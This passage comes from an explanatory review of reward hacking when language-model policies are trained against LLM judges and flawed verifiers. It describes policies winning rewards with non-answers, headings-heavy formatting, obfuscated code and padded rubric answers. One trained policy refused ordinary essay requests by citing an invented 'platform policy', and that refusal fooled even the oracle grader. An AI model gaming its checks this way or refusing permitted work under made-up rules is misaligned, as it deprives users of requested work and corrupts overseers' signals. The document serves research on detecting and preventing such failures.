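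Judges may accept a non-answer because they solve the question themselves and answer YES when their own result matches the reference. This explanation fits the results better when judges reason before giving a verdict. Zhao and colleagues had four judges reason step by step and took a majority vote over five verdicts. Qwen2.5-7B then accepted non-answers 87.6% of the time on GSM8K, 51.6% on MATH and 4.2% on AIME, and LLaMA3-8B did so 77.9%, 42.5% and about 8% of the time. Both accepted fewer non-answers on harder problems, as one would expect if they were solving the questions themselves. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K was only 12.8%. This evidence is indirect, and confirming the explanation would require the judges' written reasoning.

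#### False acceptances without the question

Removing the question works less well elsewhere. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions, the 72B judge still accepted half of the non-answers.

A judge that isn't shown the question can also fail in mathematics with a different prompt. Lyu and colleagues used a question-free prompt from Huang and colleagues, which tells the judge to reject nonsense and give its verdict as a boxed 1 or 0. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of 471 mathematics problems and "{" on 69%. In Zhao and colleagues' question-free test, the same model had accepted "Thought process:" on 12.1% of MATH problems and none of the GSM8K problems. The two tests used different problems as well as different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. But a judge that never sees the question can't be solving it, so at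 least one other mechanism must lead it to accept these answers.

The question-free prompt did not prevent exploitation during training either. In two runs with this judge, Lyu and colleagues started from a policy they had deliberately fine-tuned on a small number of non-answers, with "{" making up 2% of the examples. In both runs, the policy was exploiting the judge with "{" by step 40.

Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out of the judge's input for mathematics but advise caution in other subjects, because a judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers are equivalent. Even in mathematics, a judge may need the question to decide whether 0.5π and 90° are equivalent.

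Newer models vary just as much. With the same prompt, which leaves out the question, Qwen3.6-35B accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems but "Thought process:" on 3.2%. Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5%, the word "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings Lyu and colleagues tried. So how a judge treats one non-answer is a poor guide to how it will treat another.

#### Taking an opener for the start of a solution

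Many correct solutions begin with words like "Thought process:", and Zhao and colleagues' prompt presents the policy's response under the heading "Solution Process". A judge might treat the opener alone as the start of a solution that reaches the right answer. This would also explain the effect of removing the question, since the opener would then have no problem to introduce.

Results with different strings partly support this idea on hard problems. On AIME, the 72B judge accepted a blank space 17.9% of the time, "Thought process:" 82.3% and "Solution" 90.9%. But on GSM8K, it accepted a blank space 89.0% of the time and "Solution" 90.5%, so the opener made almost no difference. A blank space doesn't look like the start of a solution, so something else must have caused the judge to accept it.

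A judge can accept an opener that doesn't mention a solution. When Li and colleagues replaced wrong responses with the word "Okay" and a comma, Qwen3-30B accepted it on 65% of AIME problems, 85% of MATH problems and 87% of GSM8K problems. This fits the idea that the judge predicts a solution will follow, but it would also fit a judge whose verdict depends little on the response. Neither group tested the first explanation directly, so it remains a conjecture.

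#### Inventing the missing answer

The best-documented explanation is that the judge fills in the missing answer, since some judges do this in their written reasoning. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the question was 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the policy's answer was only "{". Their fine-tuned judge described this as "a set containing a single element, which is 0.3", reasoned that such a set is equivalent to the number in it, and accepted the response.

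In another example, the judge was given gibberish. It copied out the random characters, ended its reasoning without comparing them with anything, and declared the two answers equivalent. Made-up content therefore does not explain all of this judge's errors.

Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B, acting as the judge, made up text in a similar way. When the policy repeated "AuthProvider" and the reference answer was 120, the judge wrote "THE NUMBER IS 120" and accepted the response.

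The most severe version occurred in five runs that used general-verifier as the judge and the 0.5B model as the policy, all of which collapsed. General-verifier wrongly accepted about half of the 8,000 responses in each run. Many of the policy's solutions broke off early or never reached an answer, and general-verifier supplied something like an answer in its own reasoning and then approved the response. The policy wrote more than a single word, but it was earning rewards without giving an answer. General-verifier did this even though its standard prompt includes an instruction not to solve the question, so such an instruction is weak protection.

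In Huang and colleagues' runs, the same judge showed no sign of being exploited. They trained a 7B policy, applied a matching rule before the judge, and gave the judge only the extracted answer. Any of these differences could have mattered, and neither study tested them separately. A judge that reads a whole unfinished solution has more material to construct an answer from than one that reads only what is in the answer box.

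General-verifier accepts some answers with no content far more often than others. On MATH problems, Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a blank space 66.8% of the time and "Thought process:" 55.2%, but a full stop only 1.3% and "Solution" only 0.6%. The verifier may treat a full stop as a wrong answer and a blank space as a missing answer to fill in, but that does not explain why it accepts "Thought process:" so much more often than "Solution".

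Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of why a judge reached its verdict, since a model can produce a justification for a verdict it would have given anyway. For judges that answer with one word, there is no reasoning to read at all. Li and colleagues looked instead at the scores that such a judge gives to its two possible answers:

F = score of "No" − score of "Yes"

The judge accepts an answer when F is below zero. In three models, the strings that fooled the judge tended to shift its internal state in a shared direction that lowers F. But Li and colleagues examined only strings that had already succeeded, and they note that the result does not establish a cause. It also does not explain why a blank space or an opener would lead the judge to accept.

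A general tendency to accept answers may add to all of these errors. Gupta and Joshi cite one language-model judge that accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers on a set of MATH problems but rejected only 16.2% of correct ones. They also cite a mathematics reward model with the opposite tendency, which accepted 2.0% of incorrect answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. And a fixed tendency to accept cannot explain why the 72B judge accepted 87.6% of non-answers on GSM8K but none when only the question was removed.

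## Why reinforcement learning amplifies a judge's mistakes

A judge that accepts a few non-answers does little harm while the policy rarely writes them, but training changes how often the policy writes them. Suppose a policy answers 30% of questions correctly, and its judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 2% of ordinary wrong ones. (All the numbers in this example are invented for illustration.) The judge's verdict is right about 97% of the time. Suppose the judge also accepts a certain one-word reply 70% of the time, whatever the question. The average rewards are then

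- honest attempt: 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.299
- one-word reply: 0.70

The one-word reply earns more than twice as much reward, so training makes it more likely. A test of the judge's accuracy would probably miss the problem. If the policy initially writes this reply once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 1,000 responses has about a 10% chance of including it.

### When an exploit pays

Let p be the chance that an honest attempt is correct, and a the chance that the judge accepts the exploit. TPR is the judge's recall, and FPR is its false positive rate on ordinary wrong responses. The exploit pays when

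a > p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR,

or, rearranged,

p < (a − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.68 / 0.93 = 0.73, so the exploit earns more reward on average than an honest attempt on any question that the policy solves less than 73% of the time. On harder questions, an exploit can earn more even if the judge accepts it less often. One accepted only 5% of the time would still earn more on questions that the policy solves less than 3% of the time.

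A correct answer earns 0.95 on average, more than the exploit does. But the exploit earns more on average than trying to answer the question, because the policy can write the one-word reply every time but can answer correctly only 30% of the time.

### How a rare reply takes over

The replicator equation, from evolutionary biology, describes how a type spreads through a population when it does better than average. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that GRPO follows a similar rule. Let x be the share of responses that use the exploit, and let the rest be honest attempts. Then

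dx/dt = x × (exploit's reward − average reward) = x(1 − x)(0.70 − 0.299).

The odds of the exploit, x / (1 − x), grow by about 49% per time unit. If x starts at 1 in 10,000, the odds become even after ln(9,999) / 0.401 ≈ 23 time units.

| Time | Share using the exploit | Average reward | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.299 | 30.0% |
| 11.5 | 1% | 0.303 | 29.7% |
| 23 | 50% | 0.50 | 15% |
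| 34.5 | 99% | 0.70 | 0.3% |

During the first third of this period, the exploit becomes 100 times as common while the average reward barely changes. Huang and colleagues' run similarly looked normal for about 450 iterations before the rewards diverged.

A time unit here is not a training step, and the model leaves out the policy's progress on the real task. If honest attempts improve until they succeed more than 73% of the time, the exploit no longer has an advantage. The outcome therefore depends on whether the policy learns the task or the exploit faster.

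The speed of the takeover also depends on the algorithm. The replicator equation corresponds to a version of GRPO with a penalty on how far each update moves the policy. For plain GRPO, Rad and colleagues derive an equation in which the factor x(1 − x) is squared, so rare replies spread much more slowly and an exploit's starting frequency matters a great deal. With the same difference in reward, an exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 would need about 25,000 time units to reach even odds, while one that starts at 1 in 100 would need about 270.

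### Why degenerate outputs are easy to find

Rad and colleagues' equations treat each question separately, but a language model uses the same weights for all of them. The correct answer to one question is usually wrong for the next, so the policy has to learn a general skill to keep earning rewards by answering correctly. The string "Thought process:" can earn a reward unchanged on thousands of questions, and each reward pushes the weights in much the same direction. A universal exploit may therefore spread faster than the plain GRPO equation predicts.

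The policy also samples enough responses to find rare exploits. At 8,192 responses per step, the number Huang and colleagues used, a response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear in more than half of the steps.

GRPO reinforces an exploit most strongly on hard questions, because a rewarded response changes the policy more when rewards are rare. If the exploit is the only accepted response in a group of eight, its advantage is +2.65. On a question the policy never solves, the exploit may be the only response that ever earns a reward.

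GRPO may also favor short exploits because of how it handles length. Its original form divides each response's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in the response, so an advantage of +2.65 amounts to about 1.3 per token for a two-token reply and 0.005 per token for a 500-token solution. That this speeds up a collapse is inferred from the formula, and none of the three groups that recorded collapses into non-answers tested it. The division is unlikely to be essential to a collapse, since Zhao and colleagues' policy collapsed under REINFORCE, which doesn't divide by length in its standard form.

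### When hacks crowd out correct answers

Moya and colleagues derive a more general condition that does not require each response to spread independently. They divide responses into correct ones (G), wrong but accepted ones (hacks, H), and rejected ones (N). The hacked share, q, is the proportion of accepted responses that are hacks.

For each group, let s be the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises the log-probability of that group fastest. The hacked share grows exactly when

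(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. For example, a policy might learn to end every response with a confident final answer, which could help correct responses but help confident wrong ones even more.

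The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It arises because accepted hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so a larger hacked share can strengthen the push towards more hacks. Leakage can be positive or negative, and if it is negative enough, the hacked share falls.

In the simplest case, there is one question with one possible response of each kind, and the policy can adjust each probability separately. The condition then becomes

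probability of the hack > probability of the correct response.

A rare hack would become rarer here because the policy can learn to repeat the correct response to a single question. With a stream of new questions, it cannot repeat a known answer, and its honest attempts still fail most of the time. That is why the one-word reply in the opening example spreads from 1 in 10,000.

In Moya and colleagues' simulations, whether training improved correctness also depended on what share of accepted responses were hacks at the start. At 10%, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

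They also trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment made hacking unusually easy, because the hint gave the model a wrong answer that the verifier would accept, and the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct responses and hacks.

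The growth condition assumes a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct response. It also assumes gradient flow, in which updates are infinitely small and use exact averages instead of samples. Even under these assumptions, the condition applies only to the current policy, so a hacked share that is growing now may shrink later.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues also proved that nobody can reliably detect hacks from the training record alone. Two runs can have the same judge, questions and random choices even though every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The judge gives the same rewards in both runs, so the policy receives the same updates and the records are identical, even if they include every response, probability and gradient. A monitor that reads only the record must therefore raise an alarm in both cases or in neither.

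Knowing that hacks exist does not solve the problem, because for any monitor and any accepted response, some set of correctness labels fits the record and makes the monitor wrong at least half the time.

No correction based only on the record can be guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct responses. If the correct responses and the hacks swapped labels, the record would stay the same, but a correction that had reduced hacks would now reduce correct responses. A KL penalty has this limitation because it uses only the policy's probabilities. A guarantee requires outside information about correctness, such as audits of some responses.

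These results describe the worst case, which knowledge of the task can help prevent. Anyone who sees "{" as the answer to an addition problem knows that it is wrong. Zhao and colleagues could recognise the collapse they observed because they knew that a two-word opener is not a solution. The results matter most when a wrong response looks like a right one, as a subtly flawed proof can.

The proof about detection covers any training procedure whose only information about correctness comes from the judge's verdicts, so it does not require gradient flow. The limits also remain if the judge rejects some correct responses.

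### The over-optimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had measured this pattern in preference models several years earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human readers and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of responses it had labelled, and then trained policies against the smaller models. The true score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

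For reinforcement learning, the true score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It returns to the starting score at about 2.7 times that distance, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their curves peaked later and higher. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model.

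In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but did not improve the true score at any given distance. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues explain the fall by separating random error from error that a policy can exploit. Suppose the reward model's score is the sum of the true score and independent random noise, which are both normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing responses with higher scores then raises the true score by half as much as it raises the reward model's score. The noise reduces the gain but never makes the true score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the policy moving towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where its scores are less reliable.

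### How much random error training tolerates

Rad and colleagues' theory applies the same idea to accept-or-reject verdicts. It summarises a checker by

J = TPR − FPR,

the factor by which random errors shrink the learning signal. The theory assumes that all wrong responses have the same chance of acceptance. It predicts that training improves the policy when J is above zero and makes it worse when J is below zero.

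To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3B model on Python problems and randomly reversed some of the test results. The model solved 12.8% of validation problems before training.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The theory also predicts that noise slows training but does not change the final result as long as J is positive. These runs neither confirm nor refute this, because they ended after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were still behind.

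A positive J does not protect against an exploit. In the opening example, J starts at 0.93 and is still about 0.25 after the one-word reply has become dominant. The prediction fails because the judge accepts this reply far more often than other wrong responses. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that four theoretical treatments of verifier noise all assume independent errors.

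Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training tolerated considerable random error in the rewards. They trained an 8B model on short Python problems and reversed the test results for every response in some groups. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score on 90 validation problems was within one point of the 89.0 achieved with accurate rewards. With 30% reversed, it was about two points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. These estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the data are compatible with anything from a 2.9-point loss to a 1.8-point gain.

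Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it, so reversing 20% of groups still leaves 60% of the average update before clipping. Plesner and colleagues chose a new set of groups each time, so the policy had no pattern to learn.

The results were less reassuring when a language model predicted whether the code would pass each test. With a 30B judge, the policy's best score was 87.1, compared with 90.0 with accurate rewards. With a 4B judge, the policy's score peaked at 70.4, then fell to 65.2 while the judge's reward rose. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but a smaller share of the results the 4B judge accepted were correct. Each judge was used in only one run, so the comparison does not establish which of the 4B judge's errors caused the decline.

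*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also found random false positives more harmful than random false negatives. A 1.5B model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks. Its average fell to 47.8% with 10% false negatives added and to 46.8% with 10% false positives added.

Some stronger claims about how well models tolerate errors in their training data have not held up. Several studies had reported that models learned well even when all the reference answers were wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that the supposedly wrong data included correct answers. After they removed these, models trained on wrong answers did 8–10% worse in mathematics than models trained on clean data. A wrong reference answer is also a consistent error, since it rewards the same mistake every time the question appears.

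### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared random and consistent errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). They trained models on decimal addition and subtraction, where a program can check every answer, and added one kind of error at a time to the checker. With accurate rewards, the share of correct answers rose from about 20% to 90%.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on training |
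|---|---|
| Random wrong verdicts | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Stalls below the normal final result |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the normal final result |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses to almost no correct answers |

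False negatives did less damage because a policy can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every response written in English, which at first was almost all of them. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

The two trigger words had different effects because of the text that came with them. Responses with "Certainly" mostly continued with sound arithmetic. Responses with "python" contained code followed by an invented result, so rewarding the word also rewarded making up the answer.

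The checker's error rate before training poorly predicted how much it would harm the policy. Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepted near misses to accept only those on one side of the correct answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers, but the resulting policy was worse, probably because the rewards pushed it to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

An exploitable error does not always spread. When a trigger phrase was rare at the start and tended to appear in below-average answers, the policy stopped using it. This fits the idea of a race between learning the task and learning the exploit, since these models could learn arithmetic quickly. A rare exploit would have more time to spread on questions that the policy cannot learn to solve.

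*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) also found a milder effect when training used weak code tests that let some faulty programs pass. The share of false positives stayed flat in two of three sets of runs and seemed to shrink in the third. A bug that passes one problem's tests will usually fail another's, so the policy may have had no general exploit to learn.

### Seven flawed checkers compared with an exact score

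In most experiments, researchers can only estimate the true reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can calculate it for every response. A model must explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request by citing the features of the request that determined the decision. There are ten features and 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out exactly which features mattered. The true reward increases when the model cites those features and decreases when it cites irrelevant ones.

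They trained a 4B model for 150 steps with an exact checker and with seven flawed ones, and the exact checker scored every response throughout. The true score before training was 0.731. Where a table cell has two figures, they come from two runs. True scores are from 96 held-out cases, and the checkers' own scores are from the end of training.

| Checker | Flaw | True score | Checker's own score |
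|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 | 0.93, 0.89 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | 1.00, 0.99 |
| Recall only | Rewards citing the right features but ignores irrelevant ones | 0.692 | 1.00 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 0.52, 0.35 |
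| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the system's rules | 0.875, 0.840 | 0.62, 0.46 |
| Coarse categories | Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 | 0.96, 0.98 |
| Language model | Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.865 | 1.00 |

The sufficiency and recall-only checkers led to reward hacking. Neither penalized the policy for citing irrelevant features, so it learned to cite more of them. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one sufficiency run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. One response cited eight features when only three had determined the decision.

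The outcome-only checker caused a different failure. Almost every response stated the right decision and got full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the policy nothing to learn from.

Random noise lowered the true score about as much as hacking did. The noise was heavy, since misreading each of ten features 15% of the time affects about 80% of responses. But the noisy checker also gave low scores, which would have warned a developer of a problem, whereas the sufficiency checker gave near-perfect scores.

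The checkers with outdated rules or coarse categories did little harm because they still ranked most explanations in the right order. Because advantages are relative, a checker can score every response too low and still train the policy well.

The language model also did no measurable harm, but that result comes from a single run. The model only identified which features a response cited, and a program then calculated the score. Identifying cited features is much easier than deciding whether a proof or a diagnosis is correct.

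Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times with new code and different model settings. The policy always ended with a lower true score than one trained with the exact checker, and the difference was statistically clear in seven of the ten runs. But the gap was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and they could not explain why it was smaller.

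In one of these comparisons, extra training before reinforcement learning raised the starting model's score from 0.672 to 0.764, but the loss caused by the flawed checker also rose, from 0.017 to 0.087. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that their stronger policy exploited non-answers less. One possible reason is that padding an explanation requires some skill at the task, unlike giving an empty answer.

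## Wrong answers that persuade the judge

A developer can catch a collapse into one-word answers by monitoring response length. Other exploits pass that check because the policy still writes full-length responses that look like attempts at the task.

### Formatting that passes for an answer

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes a case found by accident in a comparison of 16 training runs. One run used GRPO to train a 4B policy on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o had the reference answers. Su also tracked the policy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in its training, again with GPT-4o as the grader.

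For about 400 steps, GPT-4o marked roughly 5% of the SimpleQA answers correct. Over the next few hundred steps, that share jumped to about 95%, and the share for HotpotQA rose from about 30% to 95%. This didn't happen in any of the other 15 runs.

The policy had not learned the answers. Su searched the trained policy's responses to 150 SimpleQA questions for the reference answer or its main words. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the responses correct, but only 6.7% of all 150 contained a match, slightly fewer than the 8.0% before training. Of the responses that GPT-4o accepted, 85% had no match. A text search misses correct answers that are worded differently, but no other model that Su checked showed a comparable gap between GPT-4o's marks and the text search. Su does not explain why this sample scored so far below the 95% on the training curve.

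The change was in the layout. The policy now wrote longer responses with headings, bullet points, bold text and sections labelled "Key context:". On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run.

Su tested whether layout alone could raise a score by having other models add headings and bullet points to existing responses without changing the answers. GPT-4o then graded the new versions. The figures are the percentage of responses it marked correct.

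| Policy | Questions | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Trained on a mixture of rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Before training | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Trained on a mixture of rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
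| Trained on HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

Reformatting at least tripled the SimpleQA scores of the two ordinary policies. The policy that had exploited the judge lost points in three of its four tests, probably because its original layout suited GPT-4o better. However, a model that reformats a response may also correct it, and Su reports no check that the answers stayed the same.

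Su had GPT-4o grade the same responses five times, and 95–97% of them got the same verdict every time. Taking the majority verdict would therefore have removed very few of GPT-4o's errors.

Su later replaced the judge's long prompt, which was full of examples and special cases, with five lines asking whether the two answers meant the same thing. The problem did not recur in many later runs. But it had appeared in only one of the first 16 runs, so the long prompt may not have been the cause.

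### Code in place of an answer

A policy can also exploit a judge by making its response hard to follow. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta benchmark for agents, models that act through software tools. The agents carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone, and a verifier compares every action that changes something with the one a human annotator specified. The verifier requires an exact match for values such as an email's ID and uses a language model to judge free text.

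In the search tasks, the agent looks up information and then sends the user one message with the answer, so the reward depends heavily on the language model's verdict on that message. An agent trained with this verifier learned to fill the message with increasingly complex code.

In one task, the agent had to find the person who shared the most calendar events with the user. The agent announced a result, but then gave a long, jumbled series of commands for counting attendees and never named anyone. The judge accepted this message even though it had the correct answer for comparison. A minimum length requirement would not have caught this exploit.

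*ARE* (2025), an earlier report on the same software, also describes the exploit. Both reports say that adding a check on the message's style stopped it, but neither gives figures for how often the agent used the exploit or how much it distorted the reward.

### Credit for points the response never makes

Rubrics allow a subtler exploit, where the policy attempts the task but also gets credit for criteria it has not met. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how this grows during training. They trained a 7B policy on medical prompts and on science prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 together served as the oracle.

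Every 25 steps, the researchers graded the policy's responses to 300 held-out prompts. They looked at the criteria that the judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three oracle models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three models reject four of them, the rate is 40%. If the three models disagree on a criterion, it does not count as exploited, so the rate is a cautious estimate.

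| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the reward kept rising after the oracle's score levelled off. By the end of the medical run, about two-thirds of the new credit was undeserved. The larger 14B and 32B policies did no better, with the rate again starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points.

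The policies' scores on HealthBench followed the same pattern. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B ended at 0.316 and was still improving.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each of 53,447 undeserved credits, and then grouped the descriptions:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them.
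- In 35%, the judge credited something that the response implied or left out.
- In 29%, the response covered the right topic or a related idea but did not make the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind of error were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The policy was getting more credit from the kinds of error that the judge had made from the start.

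#### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A response can also meet more of the criteria and still be worse. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same three oracle models to compare the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the model it started from. The oracle models preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the starting model's response on 78.4% without it.

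They also rated the responses on a scale from 1 to 7, without the rubric.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The balance of the rubrics may explain these changes. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to criteria that require a check for errors or penalize unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The responses became longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones.

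A better judge reduced the loss of quality but did not prevent it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 in the corresponding comparison with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

This evidence is limited to one run for each combination of judge and subject. The oracle consists of language models, although they agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. Its preference for the starting model may partly reflect a bias against long responses, since conciseness fell the most. Nobody has yet retrained the policy with rebalanced rubrics to see whether its quality recovers.

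### A refusal that also fooled the oracle

A text search exposed the exploit in Su's run, and stronger models exposed those in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that the oracle itself rewarded.

Their experiment, run at Meta and Yale, resembles Gao and colleagues' study of over-optimization. The oracle, GPT-OSS-120B, scored responses to a wide range of requests on a scale of 0 to 9. It scored overall quality because most of the requests have no single correct answer. The researchers then trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 examples to reproduce the scores.

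Some of these judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the oracle's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then trained further by reinforcement learning, which gave a higher reward the closer their score was to the oracle's. The researchers used each judge to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and the oracle graded the policies on 1,000 held-out requests.

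#### Judges that did not reason

Most policies trained with these judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. The oracle's scores rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge did not prevent it.

A KL penalty did not prevent reward hacking. Liu and colleagues trained a Llama-3.1-8B policy against the 14B judge with penalty coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and every run showed similar reward hacking. They report this test only for judges that did not reason. This result agrees with an earlier one from Gao and colleagues.

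#### Judges that reasoned

With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the oracle's scores kept rising along with the reward. The scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then sharply.

When the researchers read responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4B judge, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked. One request was for an essay of at least 350 words on which habits to change in order to succeed. The policy refused, saying that "platform policy" did not allow it to write text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal as correct and clearly explained, and an invented usage policy that banned essays, personal development plans and questions about which habits to change.

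GPT-OSS-120B treated the invented rules as real and gave the response a 9, reasoning that the refusal was correct and that the response contained nothing adversarial. Yet its prompt already included instructions to look for content designed to win a high score and to rate such responses very poorly. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times to target this trick, without success. The policy used the same strategy in all 100 responses they inspected.

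The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model in the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The scores below are win rates against that baseline, adjusted for style. The second Llama policy was trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained with the 8B pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
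| Llama-3.1-8B trained with the 4B reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

An 8B model that declined to write anything scored higher on creative writing than Gemini 2.5. The policy trained with the pairwise judge instead added invented requirements to the user's request and then met them, which also worked on the hard prompts. GPT-4.1 tended to mistake the additions for the user's own words and marked down the competing response for ignoring them. The two Qwen policies trained with reasoning judges did not reach similar scores on the benchmark.

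#### Why the oracle missed it

The judges' accuracy on fixed responses does not explain which policies fooled the oracle. Agreement in this table is 100 times Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with the oracle | Oracle's scores during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the oracle | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
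| 8B, reasoning learned without imitating the oracle | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |
| 4B, imitates the oracle's reasoning | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, imitates the oracle's reasoning | 89.3 | Keep rising |

The 4B judge agreed with the oracle slightly less often than the 14B judge did. The last two judges had both learned to reason like the oracle. A likely explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that they picked up its weaknesses along with its reasoning, so an exploit that worked on the judge also worked on the oracle.

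Even with imitation, policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge (1.7B) eventually got worse by the oracle's scores, though less severely than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart. An 8B judge that imitated very short reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, led to more severe reward hacking than one that averaged 200 tokens. The judge that led to the best oracle scores averaged 982.

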